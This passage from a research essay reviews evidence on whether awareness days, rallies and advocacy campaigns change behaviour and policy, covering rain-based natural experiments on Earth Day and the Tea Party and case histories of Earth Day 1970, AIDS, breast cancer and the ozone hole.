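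That is a tenth of the earlier percentage, although the two studies also differed in area and in what counted as quitting. The day was still excellent value. It cost about 9 pence per smoker, which works out at roughly £126 for each person who quit for good, and Kotz and colleagues put the cost of an extra year of life at about £82. (One of the four authors sat on No Smoking Day's board.)

Participation in an awareness day can recover or grow as the day gets older. Among smokers who knew about No Smoking Day, the share who took part fell from 18% in 1994 to 7% in 2001, but in 2005 19% quit or cut down on the day. *Australian R U OK?Day campaign* evaluated a suicide-prevention day on which Australians ask people they know whether they are all right. Between 2014 and 2017, awareness of it rose from 66% to 78% and participation from 19% to 32%. These figures are self-reported, and people can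 easily say they asked a friend when they didn't, but the trend suggests growing interest.

No Smoking Day is also a rare case of an awareness day being linked to government spending. In a submission to REF, the British system for assessing research, a university claimed that the evaluation by Kotz and colleagues helped secure national investment in a later campaign, Stoptober, which asks smokers to stop for 28 days in October. Universities have a reason to overstate their influence in these submissions. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that officials responded to evidence that the day changed behavior, not whether they felt public pressure because of it.

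Stoptober shows why a campaign should not be judged by one good year. An evaluation of the first campaign, in 2012, credited it with 350,000 extra quit attempts, and other countries later copied it. *Impact of the "Stoptober" Smoking Cessation Campaign in England* (Kuipers, West and colleagues, 2019) analyzed surveys of 51,399 people from 2007 to 2017. In 2012, the odds that a person had recently tried to quit were 1.92 times as high in October as in other months. The ratio was 1.84 in 2015, but it was 0.66 in 2014 and 0.67 in 2016, meaning the odds were lower in October than in other months.

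Money may explain some of this. The ratio averaged 1.35 in the four years of heavy government spending and 0.90 in the two low-budget years, which showed no sign of an effect. But the difference was not statistically significant, and 2014 was a high-budget year. An organizer who evaluated only 2012 would have been far too optimistic, while the 2014 results alone might have led them to shut the campaign down.

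### Breast Cancer Awareness Month and Earth Hour

Breast Cancer Awareness Month, held every October, is probably the best-known health observance in the United States. *Evaluating the impact of health awareness events on Google search frequency* says it aims to teach women about early detection, help patients and raise money for research. Glynn and colleagues (2011) found that Google searches for "breast cancer" rose every October from 2004 to 2009, and that the campaign affected searches more than the lung and prostate cancer campaigns did. Interest on Twitter seems to rise briefly and then fall. *Evaluating the Global Impact of Stroke Awareness Month* found that most tweets about the stroke month were one-off rather than spread over the month, and noted the same pattern in earlier research on the breast cancer month.

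Jacobsen and Jacobsen (2011) used cancer registries to see whether more women were diagnosed with breast cancer soon after the October awareness campaign. Diagnoses rose in November in the mid-1990s, when breast cancer advocacy was expanding across the country. In other periods they found little sign of an effect. One likely reason is that a campaign about early detection has the most effect on people who haven't yet heard the message, and by the 2000s few American women hadn't heard it. Advocates were also winning large sums for research in the 1990s, so it is hard to separate the campaign's effect from that of the wider movement.

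Earth Hour, which the conservation group WWF started in Sydney in 2007, asks people to switch off their lights for an hour in March. Olexsak and Meier (2014) collected 274 measurements of electricity use during the event from ten countries and found an average fall of 4%, with results ranging from a 2% rise to a 28% fall. A 4% saving for one hour a year equals about two and a half minutes of normal use. WWF describes the event as symbolic and doesn't present it as a way to save energy, so the figure is more useful as a measure of participation. It reflects what people did rather than what they told a survey, but it doesn't separate households from city councils that turned off their floodlights.

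WWF also credits Earth Hour with policy changes. In Russia, it used the 2012 event to collect more than 100,000 signatures for a law to protect the seas from oil pollution, and parliament passed one that December. In Argentina, campaigners used the 2013 event to promote a marine protected area at Burdwood Bank in the South Atlantic, and congress created it that year.

In both cases the organizers had a specific demand that legislators could meet, which should help under Kingdon's theory. But WWF chose which examples to publicize, so any failures are missing. The Russian law also came only two years after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and officials might have acted on offshore oil without a petition. A better test would compare how often Earth Hour organizers won specific demands, across every country where they made them, with how often WWF won similar demands without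 the event.

### Why there is so little evidence on policy

Recent evaluations have mostly measured publicity and online attention rather than later effects. *Today Is My Day*, a 2021 study of disability campaigns, describes earlier research that measured press coverage, Google searches and Twitter activity. The study of Stroke Awareness Month found that just under 5% of tweets about stroke in 2022 were aimed at raising awareness. *The Digital Impact of Neurosurgery Awareness Month* found that the month accounted for 1.6% of tweets about neurosurgery, and that people searched for its name too rarely for Google Trends to provide usable data. *Establishing an international awareness day for paediatric rheumatic diseases*, written by the day's organizers, reported that 533,955 accounts saw its hashtag on the day, but this figure doesn't measure whether children saw specialists any sooner.

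Almost no evaluations seem to count bills, budgets or parliamentary questions before and after an awareness day. *Sepsis brought him to his knees*, a Canadian study from 2025, observed that many health awareness days have still had little evaluation of any kind. The effect on policy is therefore unknown, though there may be one. The organizers of an AI day, who depend on policy, can reasonably expect more searches on the date, but they can infer little from the Smokeout's success with quitlines about what a legislature would do.

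Part of the reason for the gap is statistical. The Smokeout study had 2,191 daily figures, enough for a 25% jump to stand out. An annual health budget provides only six figures over the same period, and an election or a recession could easily change the budget by more than any awareness day would.

Parliamentary questions would be a better place to start, because they are public, dated and fairly numerous. Evaluators could count the questions about a disease each week, forecast the count for the week of its awareness day, and compare the forecast with the actual count, as with searches. They would also need to check the total for the year, because the day could produce a spike without adding any questions. A member who already planned to ask about sepsis, for example, might wait until World Sepsis Day, September 13, when the question would get more notice.

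To measure an awareness day's effect on laws and budgets, researchers could compare states or countries that adopted the day at different times, but governments may adopt a day because concern is already rising. The weather on the first Earth Day provided a natural experiment that avoids this problem.

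## Natural experiments on Earth Day and mass rallies

Between 20 and 25 million Americans, roughly one in ten, took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970. The weather was good in much of the country, but the Northeast and the northern plains had more rain. Economists have used these weather differences, and similar ones on the day of a later set of rallies, to estimate the effects of higher attendance.

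### How rain stands in for an experiment

Comparing towns with large rallies to towns with small ones would be misleading, because people who already care about an issue are more likely to turn out. But rain also changes turnout, and it is unrelated to local opinion.

Researchers first check that rain did reduce turnout. They then compare what happened later in places where it rained and places where it didn't. Seattle differs from Phoenix in many ways besides its weather, so they compare places with a similar chance of rain on that date, or measure how far each place's rainfall departed from its usual level. Finally, they may divide one difference by the other:

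effect of one extra participant = difference in the later outcome / difference in turnout

Suppose rain keeps 100 people away from a county's rally, and the party they support gets 300 fewer votes there at the next election. Dividing 300 by 100 gives 3 votes per participant. This calculation is valid only if the rain affected votes solely by changing turnout at the rally, a condition called the *exclusion restriction*. If the rain also kept a television crew away, the missing coverage may explain some of the lost votes, in which case the true figure is below 3. Researchers who skip the division need only a weaker condition, that the weather didn't affect votes in some way unrelated to the rally. They can then conclude that good weather at the rally mattered, whether through turnout, news coverage or the mood of the crowd.

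The method works only when rain predicts attendance. Researchers who tried to repeat it for the Women's March of January 2017 found that rain did not predict attendance at that event.

### Earth Day, 10 to 20 years later

In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) compared American communities that had unusually wet or dry weather on April 22, 1970. Americans did not widely celebrate Earth Day again until 1990, so outcomes in the 1970s and 1980s reflect a single event rather than a yearly one.

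Hungerman and Moorthy measured opinion using the General Social Survey, which asked Americans between 1977 and 1993 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. Among the 5,161 respondents who had been under 20 on Earth Day in 1970, an extra 4 millimeters of rain that day (about one standard deviation) went with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in opposition to environmental spending. Their coefficients imply that the share who thought the country spent too little, which averaged 74%, was about 3 percentage points lower with the extra rain. The effect was strongest for people who had been at school in 1970. Among respondents of all ages, the effect was smaller and disappeared once Hungerman and Moorthy controlled for local conditions and region.

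Hungerman and Moorthy present this as evidence against Downs, who used the environment as an example of an issue that fades from public attention. But the survey question measures people's opinions, not how much attention they pay to the issue. The environment could have become a lower priority for the public, as Downs said, while people who grew up in the drier towns stayed slightly more willing to spend money on it.

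Hungerman and Moorthy also studied air pollution, using carbon monoxide readings from between 200 and a little over 300 counties in most years. In these counties, an extra 2.5 millimeters of rain (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.115 parts per million more carbon monoxide between 1970 and 1988, about one twenty-fifth of the general fall in carbon monoxide over the period. They found no effect on ozone and other pollutants that can drift for hundreds of miles, which is what they expected if people were changing their local behavior.

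The difference in carbon monoxide became statistically significant only about five years after Earth Day. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that the students whose opinions had changed needed time to grow up and start driving. They calculate that young drivers could account for the whole difference in 1975 if those affected by Earth Day polluted about 30% less. They point out that emissions from the average car fell by even more between 1970 and 1975. Still, 30% seems a large effect for slightly better weather on one day.

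The strangest result is that four extra millimeters of rain on Earth Day in 1970 went with an increase of about 0.12 percentage points in the share of babies born with a congenital abnormality between 1980 and 1988. Since only about 1% of babies had one, this is a relative increase of more than a tenth. Provisional data on births from 1969 to 1971 showed no significant link with the rain, so the difference doesn't seem to have existed before Earth Day could have had an effect. But Hungerman and Moorthy found no robust effect on birth weight, and a tenth is a very large increase for a few millimeters of rain at least ten years earlier.

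The study also had little data on turnout. In a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, only 48 recalled joining a demonstration, protest march or sit-in in 1970. Four millimeters of rain reduced the share who recalled joining one by a little under one percentage point, but the estimate varied with the statistical model. Many Earth Day events were litter cleanups or *teach-ins* (public lectures and discussions), which respondents may not have counted as demonstrations. The study therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of better weather but can't show how much each extra participant achieved.

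Another problem is that the General Social Survey recorded where people lived when they answered, which was often not where they had spent Earth Day. Among people who were under 20 at the time, the estimated effect was about as large for those who had moved from another state since the age of 16 as for those who had stayed in the same city, although both estimates were imprecise. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that the newcomers adopted their neighbors' values or chose places that suited their own. The same pattern could also appear if wet and dry places differed for reasons unrelated to Earth Day.

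These results don't show how Earth Day affected national law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 applied to all counties, whether or not it rained there on Earth Day, so comparing rainy counties with dry ones can't show whether Earth Day helped pass it. Hungerman and Moorthy say their estimates leave out such national benefits, which would add to the local ones.

### The Tea Party rallies and Congress

The closest evidence on policy comes from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the federal government's response to the 2008 financial crisis. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for US tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies nationwide. The date was fixed in advance, as it is for an awareness day, so organizers could not move a rally to avoid rain.

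In *Do Political Protests Matter*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied 2,758 counties, 588 of which had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day. The wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008. On average, 0.16% of a county's population attended a rally, and rain reduced this by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. The table shows how places without rain differed afterwards.

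| Outcome | Difference where it did not rain |
|---|---|
| Local newspaper stories about the Tea Party that week | 20–25% more |
| Local Tea Party organizers in 2010 | 13% more |
| Attendance at the April 2010 rallies | About double |
| Donations to a national Tea Party fund, 2010 | 14% more |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | 5.7 points higher (average 12%) |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010, as a share of population | 1.04 points higher (average 15%) |
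| Representatives' conservative voting score in 2010 (0 to 100) | 3.2 to 4.3 points higher |

Madestam and colleagues estimated that each extra protester added 12.6 Republican votes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21. Most of those votes must have come from people who did not attend. The researchers calculated that the rallies as a whole added between 3.2 and 5.8 million Republican votes, but they warned that this assumes every protester had the same effect as those whom rain kept at home would have had.

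The voting score comes from the American Conservative Union, an advocacy group that rated House members on 24 votes in 2010. A difference of about four points equals one extra conservative vote out of 24. That is small compared with the gap of about 85 points between the average Democrat and the average Republican, but it was measured among members already in office, so it isn't a result of voters replacing them. Democrats whose districts had dry weather were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the 2010 election. Only about a dozen of the 256 Democrats in the data retired, so a few members' decisions could have produced much of that difference.

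These effects are closer to policy adoption than any measured for an awareness day, but they don't include adoption itself. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that many bills would have passed regardless of how one member voted. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010 despite fierce opposition from the Tea Party.

Madestam and colleagues think that the rallies changed local opinion and built local groups, and that representatives then responded to both. They doubt that representatives responded because large crowds showed them something new about what voters wanted. A representative who knows that it rained should make allowances for a small crowd. Any mistaken impression should also fade as polls and letters bring better information, but the difference in voting scores was, if anything, larger in 2010 than in 2009.

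### School strikes and the German Greens

*The Power of Youth* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2022), the best study of climate strikes, used cell phone location data and records of nearly 4,000 protests to estimate how many people in each part of Germany joined the Fridays for Future school strikes of 2019. It did not depend on rain in the same way. Most of the strikers were too young to vote, so any effect on elections had to come mainly through other people's votes.

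Support for the German Green Party grew more in places where more people joined the Fridays for Future strikes. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections* reports that the researchers attributed about 7% of the party's gains between 2019 and 2021 to the protests, which had their effect partly through children influencing their parents. If the Greens gained ten percentage points in an election, a 7% share would be 0.7 points.

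Places with many strikers may have been shifting toward the Greens anyway, for example because young graduates were moving there. The researchers tried to account for this in several ways, but could not rule it out without random assignment. The final version, *The relationship between the youth-led Fridays for Future climate movement and voting* (Flückiger, Fabel and Ludwig, 2025), has a more cautious title than the working paper, which was framed around whether the movement had managed to "influence" voters. The result supports the Tea Party finding that protests can affect people who stay at home, but is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

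### Two objections to using the weather

The political scientist Jonathan Mellon reviewed 185 studies that used weather in this way and found that they had linked it to 137 variables, according to *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on a statistics blog. The World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV* gives a later count of at least 195 variables. Each variable is a possible violation of the exclusion restriction. For instance, if rain affects people's incomes and incomes affect votes, a study that attributes the whole difference in votes to a rally may be wrong.

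How much this matters depends on the study. A dry season can ruin a harvest and change a region's politics, but rain on a single day in April is unlikely to affect incomes for long. The more obvious problem for the Tea Party study is that rain may have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who came, or discouraged journalists from covering them. Madestam and colleagues raise both possibilities. Either would undermine the estimate of 12.6 votes per protester, but not the broader claim that a successful rally helped the movement.

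The second, more serious objection is that rain falls over whole regions at once, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 separate experiments. A statistician who commented on the Tea Party study thought the effective number was closer to five or ten. Political trends are also regional, so if a storm happened to cover states that were already moving left, the rain would appear to have caused the shift. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) used simulations to show that standard tests can detect a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. PoliSciData's *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* describes a similar problem in research on American elections, where the usual methods may understate the uncertainty.

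The best available check is a *placebo test*, in which researchers repeat the analysis with rain from a day when no rally took place, such as an April day in 1983. That rain has the same kind of regional pattern, so it should produce the same kind of accidental correlation. Researchers do this for many such days and count how often the rain has a larger apparent effect, in either direction, than the rain on the day of the event. By convention, they call the event's effect statistically significant if this happens on fewer than 5% of the days. Hungerman and Moorthy used about 500 April days from 1968 to 1990, and Madestam and colleagues used 627 from 1980 to 2008.

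| Result | Placebo days with a larger effect |
|---|---|
| Earth Day: support for environmental spending, under 20 in 1970 | 1.0% |
| Earth Day: support for environmental spending, all ages | 36% |
| Earth Day: carbon monoxide | 8% |
| Earth Day: congenital abnormalities | 1.2% |
| Tea Party: attendance in 2009 | 1.0% |
| Tea Party: local organizers in 2010 | 4.8% |
| Tea Party: attendance in 2010 | 9.1% |
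| Tea Party: Republican vote share in 2010 | 9.1% |
| Tea Party: representatives' voting score in 2010 | 9.1% |
| Tea Party: all outcomes combined | 2.9% |

The effect of Earth Day on the opinions of people who were young at the time passes this test, but the effect on people of all ages clearly does not. The carbon monoxide result is doubtful. The result for congenital abnormalities passes, but its size makes it hard to accept without a second study.

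The overall claim that good weather helped the Tea Party holds up better than most of its parts. The evidence for an effect on representatives' votes, which matters most for policy, is suggestive. It is more convincing to readers who think a one-directional test is fair, because only 3.2% of placebo days gave a larger effect in the direction Madestam and colleagues had predicted. But nobody can repeat April 15, 2009, and a single day's weather is weak evidence for a general rule about protests and legislators.

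### What the gatherings left behind

Both American studies suggest that the effects lasted because people met locally and kept working together. Madestam and colleagues cite interviews by Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that strangers who met at Tea Party rallies often founded local groups. The groups met regularly, which may be why places where it stayed dry for the 2009 rally had a much larger one the next year. Extra newspaper coverage is a less likely explanation for the lasting effects. After the first week, the difference in coverage between wet and dry areas was usually close to zero and returned only around a few events, such as the 2010 rallies.

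Hungerman and Moorthy give the example of Albion, Michigan, where a geology student named Walt Pomeroy led an Earth Day cleanup of the Kalamazoo River. The city turned part of the riverbank into a park and opened a recycling center. Pomeroy founded a confederation that grew to represent more than 100 student environmental groups, and later became a regional vice president of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group. Hungerman and Moorthy note that he might have had a similar career without Earth Day, but the example shows how one day could have local effects that lasted for decades. Such effects are more plausible because about 10,000 high schools took part and opinion changed most clearly among people of school age.

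The studies support holding events in many places and giving those who come something to join. The Tea Party held rallies in hundreds of congressional districts 19 months before an election, which meant many representatives could expect to face the people who had attended. A single march in a capital, like the London marches on AI, gives most legislators no such reason to worry about their own seats. The studies don't rule out an effect from passive exposure to a message. People who watched Earth Day on television saw much the same broadcast in wet and dry places, so comparing those places can't detect the broadcast's effect. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest this as one reason why they found so little effect on adults.

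## Case histories of health and environmental campaigns

To judge whether a campaign helped to produce a national law, historians have to rely on the order of events and on what the people involved said and wrote, because comparing rainy counties with dry ones can't show this. The order of events can rule out some claims. For example, a ribbon that first appeared in 1991 did not bring about a law that the president signed in 1990. But the order can also mislead, because politicians who know a campaign's big day is coming sometimes act before it.

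### Earth Day 1970

On January 28, 1969, an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and fouled miles of beaches. Gaylord Nelson, a senator from Wisconsin, had tried for years to interest his colleagues in pollution. *The Spirit of the First Earth Day* (Lewis, 1990) describes how a magazine article about anti-war teach-ins gave him a new idea that August. In September he announced a national teach-in on the environment. He said he wanted to "force the issue" into the country's political dialogue, so he was seeking a place on the policy agenda more than any particular law.

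| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1969 | Santa Barbara oil spill |
| September 1969 | Nelson announces the teach-in |
| November 1969 | White House starts to study a single environmental agency |
| January 1, 1970 | President Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act |
| February 10, 1970 | Nixon asks Congress for national air quality standards |
| **April 22, 1970** | **Earth Day** |
| June 1970 | House passes its clean air bill, 374 to 1 |
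| July 9, 1970 | Nixon sends Congress his plan for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| September 22, 1970 | Senate passes its clean air bill, 73 to 0 |
| December 2, 1970 | EPA opens |
| December 31, 1970 | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act |

The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to report on the likely environmental effects of their projects, came before Earth Day. Members of Congress discussed a national environmental policy at a joint meeting in July 1968, so the idea also predated the oil spill. In *Earth Day What It Meant*, Nelson attributed the act to the same public pressure that later produced Earth Day.

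The EPA opened after Earth Day, but the plan for it was already under way. EPA's *The Guardian* (1992) traces it to November 1969, when Nixon's staff told Roy Ash, a businessman advising on government reform, to consider putting all federal environmental work in one agency. Ash recommended a separate regulator the following April. In *Earth Day Recollections*, Whitaker (1988), Nixon's environmental adviser, gives an administrative reason for the agency as well as a political one. He recalled that 44 agencies in nine departments shared the work while cabinet members argued over who should lead.

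However, the White House had known since September that the teach-ins were coming. The Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis* describes how Nixon's staff expected Earth Day speakers to attack him, especially Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, a likely rival in the 1972 election. The staff tried to weaken the criticism with publicity around the signing in January, an environmental theme in the State of the Union address and the message to Congress in February. In March, Nixon privately told his staff that he didn't want to be bothered with the details.

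Earth Day probably influenced policy before it took place. It is hard to say how much, because the environment also seemed to be a strong issue in states that Nixon needed, and Muskie would have been a rival even without the teach-ins.

The best evidence that Earth Day influenced later policy concerns the Clean Air Act. Rogers (1990), who had chaired the House subcommittee that handled the bill, explained in *The Clean Air Act of 1970* why Congress acted so fast. A 1967 law had made the states responsible for controlling pollution within regions that the federal government would designate. By 1970, officials had designated fewer than three dozen of the 100 or more regions they expected, and no state had a full program. In Rogers's account, Congress chose national standards and deadlines because the 1967 law had failed, and passed them quickly because Earth Day had made the issue a higher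 priority. He was answering critics who thought Congress had rushed, so he had a reason to stress the preparation behind the act.

Daniels, Follett and Davis emphasize the role of politicians in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*. Nixon asked for a tougher law, and Muskie, who hoped to be president, pushed through an even tougher one. Nixon's own administration proposed the national standards, and many important provisions came from closed meetings where most participants were not environmentalists. According to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020), Nixon considered vetoing the final bill because of its requirements for carmakers. But neither man would have had much reason to compete over an issue that voters ignored, so public pressure and political rivalry are compatible explanations.

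People at Earth Day events made many different demands. In Washington, about 2,500 demonstrators opposed oil leases on public land. In Boston, protesters against supersonic planes blocked an airport corridor, and in West Virginia a citizens' group dumped five tons of litter on courthouse steps. Senator Birch Bayh called for a national pollution agency, which the White House was already considering. Maryland's governor signed 21 environmental bills and resolutions that day, but the legislature had already passed them, so Earth Day provided at most a deadline and an occasion for the signing.

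The organizers made their most specific demand after Earth Day. Denis Hayes, whom Nelson had hired to coordinate the event, and his colleagues campaigned to defeat 12 members of Congress with bad environmental records in the 1970 elections. Seven of the "Dirty Dozen" lost. Hayes said that politicians of all stripes took notice, as quoted in Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again* (2019). But the organizers had deliberately chosen members in tight races. If each had an even chance of losing anyway, about six would have lost without the campaign.

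Pete McCloskey, Earth Day's Republican co-chair, told KQED that Congress enacted the great environmental laws in the four years after the November 1970 elections. He included the Clean Air Act, though both chambers had passed versions of it before the elections. The Clean Water Act of 1972, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto, fits his account better.

### What changed in opinion and organization

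In 1965, 17% of Americans chose pollution when asked to pick, from a list of ten, the three problems that most needed the government's attention. In late April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53% did, according to a review of polls in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute. Whitaker cites White House polls in which the share who considered protecting the environment important rose from 1% in May 1969 to 25% in May 1971. Neither comparison can isolate Earth Day's effect, because both periods included other influences, such as Nixon's own speeches.

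Pollution soon lost salience, but people remained concerned about it. After 1970, far fewer people named pollution unprompted as one of the biggest problems facing them. Yet when pollsters asked about air pollution directly, the share who called it "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976. High salience had helped the Clean Air Act through Congress, and both the law and the Environmental Protection Agency survived the drop in salience, as Downs would have predicted.

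The historian Adam Rome, who wrote a book about the first Earth Day, attributes most of its influence to the work of organizing it. In an essay for the history blog Process, he writes that Nelson rejected a plan, run from Washington, to choose organizers at 40 institutions, and instead let tens of thousands of local people run their own events. Most belonged to groups formed for the event. They spent weeks or months deciding what counted as an environmental issue, whom to invite and whose money to accept, which Rome considers excellent training for later activism. Many of the groups continued afterward, and some campaigned for laws.

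Rome interviewed dozens of the organizers and found many still active in the cause decades later. Those who had lost interest were probably harder to find, so the interviews may overstate how many stayed. University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970* gives other evidence of lasting organization, citing new lobbying groups in Washington and the state capitals and environment beats at newspapers. Rome's first chapter, reproduced in Macmillan's *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, says that commentators did not speak of "the environmental movement" until the run-up to Earth Day. It also notes that President Johnson had already signed almost 300 conservation and beautification measures in the 1960s. Earth Day brought together people who had worked separately, when federal policy was already changing.

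### Earth Day as a yearly observance

Later Earth Days are a useful comparison with the first because they kept its name, date and cause. In *The History of Earth Day* (Curwood, 2026), Rome says that Nelson had planned a single event and that most later ones have been much tamer and mainly for children. Rome's students all told him they expected almost nothing of Earth Day in 2026.

Rome counts only one other Earth Day as nationally organized, the twentieth anniversary in 1990. Its budget was $3 million, about 15 times that of the original. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act later that year, but this may not have been a second success for Earth Day. Rogers, writing before the anniversary, already expected Congress to pass the amendments in 1990, and he cited acid rain, fouled beaches and the 1988 presidential election as reasons for public concern. Governments later chose Earth Day,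 April 22, 2016, for the signing of the Paris climate agreement, but they had adopted its text four months earlier.

It is difficult to name a federal law that any Earth Day after 1970 helped to pass. The yearly event may still do some good, for instance by discouraging legislators from weakening existing laws, but that effect would be hard to detect. Its record suggests that a date that has been widely recognized for decades doesn't produce policy by itself.

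### AIDS

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987. It wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let dying patients have new drugs sooner. Almost from the start, its symbol was a pink triangle above the words "Silence = Death", which six gay activists had recently put on posters around Manhattan.

On October 11, 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland with detailed demands about drug trials and approvals. Eight days later, the agency announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. Vice President George H. W. Bush, who led a task force on deregulation, had already asked the FDA for such procedures that summer, so the timing alone doesn't show that the protest caused the change. Patients who wanted drugs sooner and conservatives who wanted less regulation were asking for some of the same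 changes.

ACT UP's influence is clearer in the "parallel track", a plan to give experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Members who had taught themselves the science developed proposals and argued for them with officials. Anthony Fauci, who directed much of the government's AIDS research, endorsed the idea in June 1989, and the government made it formal policy in 1992.

The first World AIDS Day was on December 1, 1988, seven weeks after the FDA protest, so it played no part in the agency's announcement. It did come before the Ryan White CARE Act, which pays for the care of people with HIV. Senators Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch introduced that bill in March 1990, with support from AIDS organizations and cities whose hospitals were struggling with the cost. Its sponsors named it after an Indiana teenager with hemophilia who had caught HIV from a blood product and whose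 school had tried to keep him out.

White died on April 8, 1990. The Senate passed the bill by 95 votes to 4 in May, and President Bush signed it on August 18. For the first year, Congress provided only about a quarter of the money it had authorized. Most Americans with AIDS were gay men or people who injected drugs, and many voters had little sympathy for them, so it was easier for senators to name the law after a schoolboy.

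Members of Visual AIDS, a New York arts organization, devised the red ribbon in the spring of 1991, taking the idea from the yellow ribbons that Americans wore during the Gulf War. Visual AIDS's *Red Ribbon Launched* dates the public launch to the Tony Awards on June 2, 1991, more than nine months after Bush signed the CARE Act. One member of the group described the ribbon to the Los Angeles Times (1993) as an expression of "compassion and concern", and it carried no demand for a law or a budget.

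AIDS was already well ahead of other diseases in funding around 1990, before anyone wore the ribbon, so the timing gives little evidence that the ribbon had a large effect. It might have helped to protect AIDS funding in later years. In 2006, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, spent $2.9 billion on AIDS, while the median for the 29 conditions in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* was $335 million.

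### Breast cancer

Breast Cancer Awareness Month began in October 1985 with support from the American Cancer Society and a drug company. Its main message was that women should have mammograms. The campaign for research money began in 1991, when advocacy groups formed the National Breast Cancer Coalition. That October the coalition collected about 600,000 letters to the president and Congress. In early 1992 it held its own hearings, where scientists discussed how much money they could usefully spend. It then asked Congress for an extra $300 million a year.

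A 1990 budget agreement prevented Congress from moving money out of defense into domestic programs. Senator Tom Harkin got around this by putting breast cancer research in the defense budget, where the Army already had a small program. Congress approved $210 million for the research in the fall of 1992. The program still exists and has spent about $4 billion. At the coalition's urging, it gave patient advocates seats alongside scientists on the panels that assess proposals.

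The Susan G. Komen foundation gave pink ribbons to runners at a New York race in 1991. The big ribbon campaign started in October 1992, when *Self* magazine and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder handed them out at makeup counters across the country. By then the coalition had spent a year lobbying, and the Senate had voted for the money in September.

The pink ribbon's predecessor came with a political demand. Charlotte Haley, a Californian whose relatives had had breast cancer, made peach-colored ribbons at home and attached them to cards. On the cards, she complained that only 5% of the National Cancer Institute's budget went to prevention and asked people to help "wake up our legislators". The magazine *Self* wanted to use her ribbon, but she refused because she thought the plan was too commercial, so it chose pink instead. The pink ribbon became famous without a political demand, and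 critics later attacked the marketing around it.

The awareness month had run for six years without producing a comparable increase in research money, while the coalition secured one in about 18 months. But the month may have helped the coalition collect 600,000 letters, and the coalition had other advantages. The Cold War had just ended, which made defense money easier to redirect, and AIDS activists had recently shown what patients could win.

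### The ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. This layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1984, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group founded a month before the first Earth Day, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to go further. A later settlement committed the agency to decide on new rules by late 1987.

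The warning, the ban and the lawsuit all came before the famous image of the ozone hole. British scientists reported in May 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. NASA used satellite data to make colored maps of the thinning, which people began to call a "hole". On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

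The image of the ozone hole came early enough to help the talks on CFCs, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its role. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole, so delegates relied on the broader theory of ozone depletion and on computer models. The pictures may still have increased pressure on ministers at home. Once scientists had established the cause, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs entirely.

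Specific demands came mostly from governments. For example, American negotiators proposed to freeze CFC production and then cut it by up to 95%. The industry was divided. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could accept international limits. It expected to develop substitutes and preferred a global rule to one that bound only American companies. European producers opposed limits for longer. In December 1994, the UN General Assembly proclaimed September 16 the ozone layer's international day, seven years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, which the day commemorates.

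### A comparison of 53 diseases

These four campaigns are famous partly because policy changed around them, so they can't show how often advocacy works. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best compared 53 diseases, some with strong advocacy and some with weak, between 1989 and 2007. For each disease and year, she recorded federal research funding, advocacy, and the number and characteristics of the people who died. According to Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012), diseases with strong advocacy organizations received millions of dollars more over the period than those with weaker ones.

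Best estimated that each extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with another $25,000 in research funding the following year. Funding also tended to rise with the number of nonprofits for a disease. Lobbying may not have caused the increase, because groups may lobby harder when they can see that money is coming, for example after a scientific advance. The estimate is also an average, so it may not hold for a particular disease. #MEAction's *Research* (2018), a fundraising post by an advocacy group for people with myalgic encephalomyelitis (chronic fatigue syndrome), quotes a donor who hoped the government would add 25 times her gift. A reader replied that federal funding for the disease had just fallen despite the group's efforts.

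Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat reached a similar conclusion in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science*. They compared 955 rare diseases and found that those whose advocates lobbied had more political support. According to a summary by NYU Stern, Hegde's business school, lobbying affected NIH grants and may work partly by giving officials useful information.

Neither result is about awareness days or ribbons. Best measured organizations and lobbying, so on this evidence ribbons would help only if they brought those organizations money or members. Best argues in *Common Enemies* (2019) that they often do, because wearing ribbons and running in charity races taught millions of Americans to donate and volunteer.

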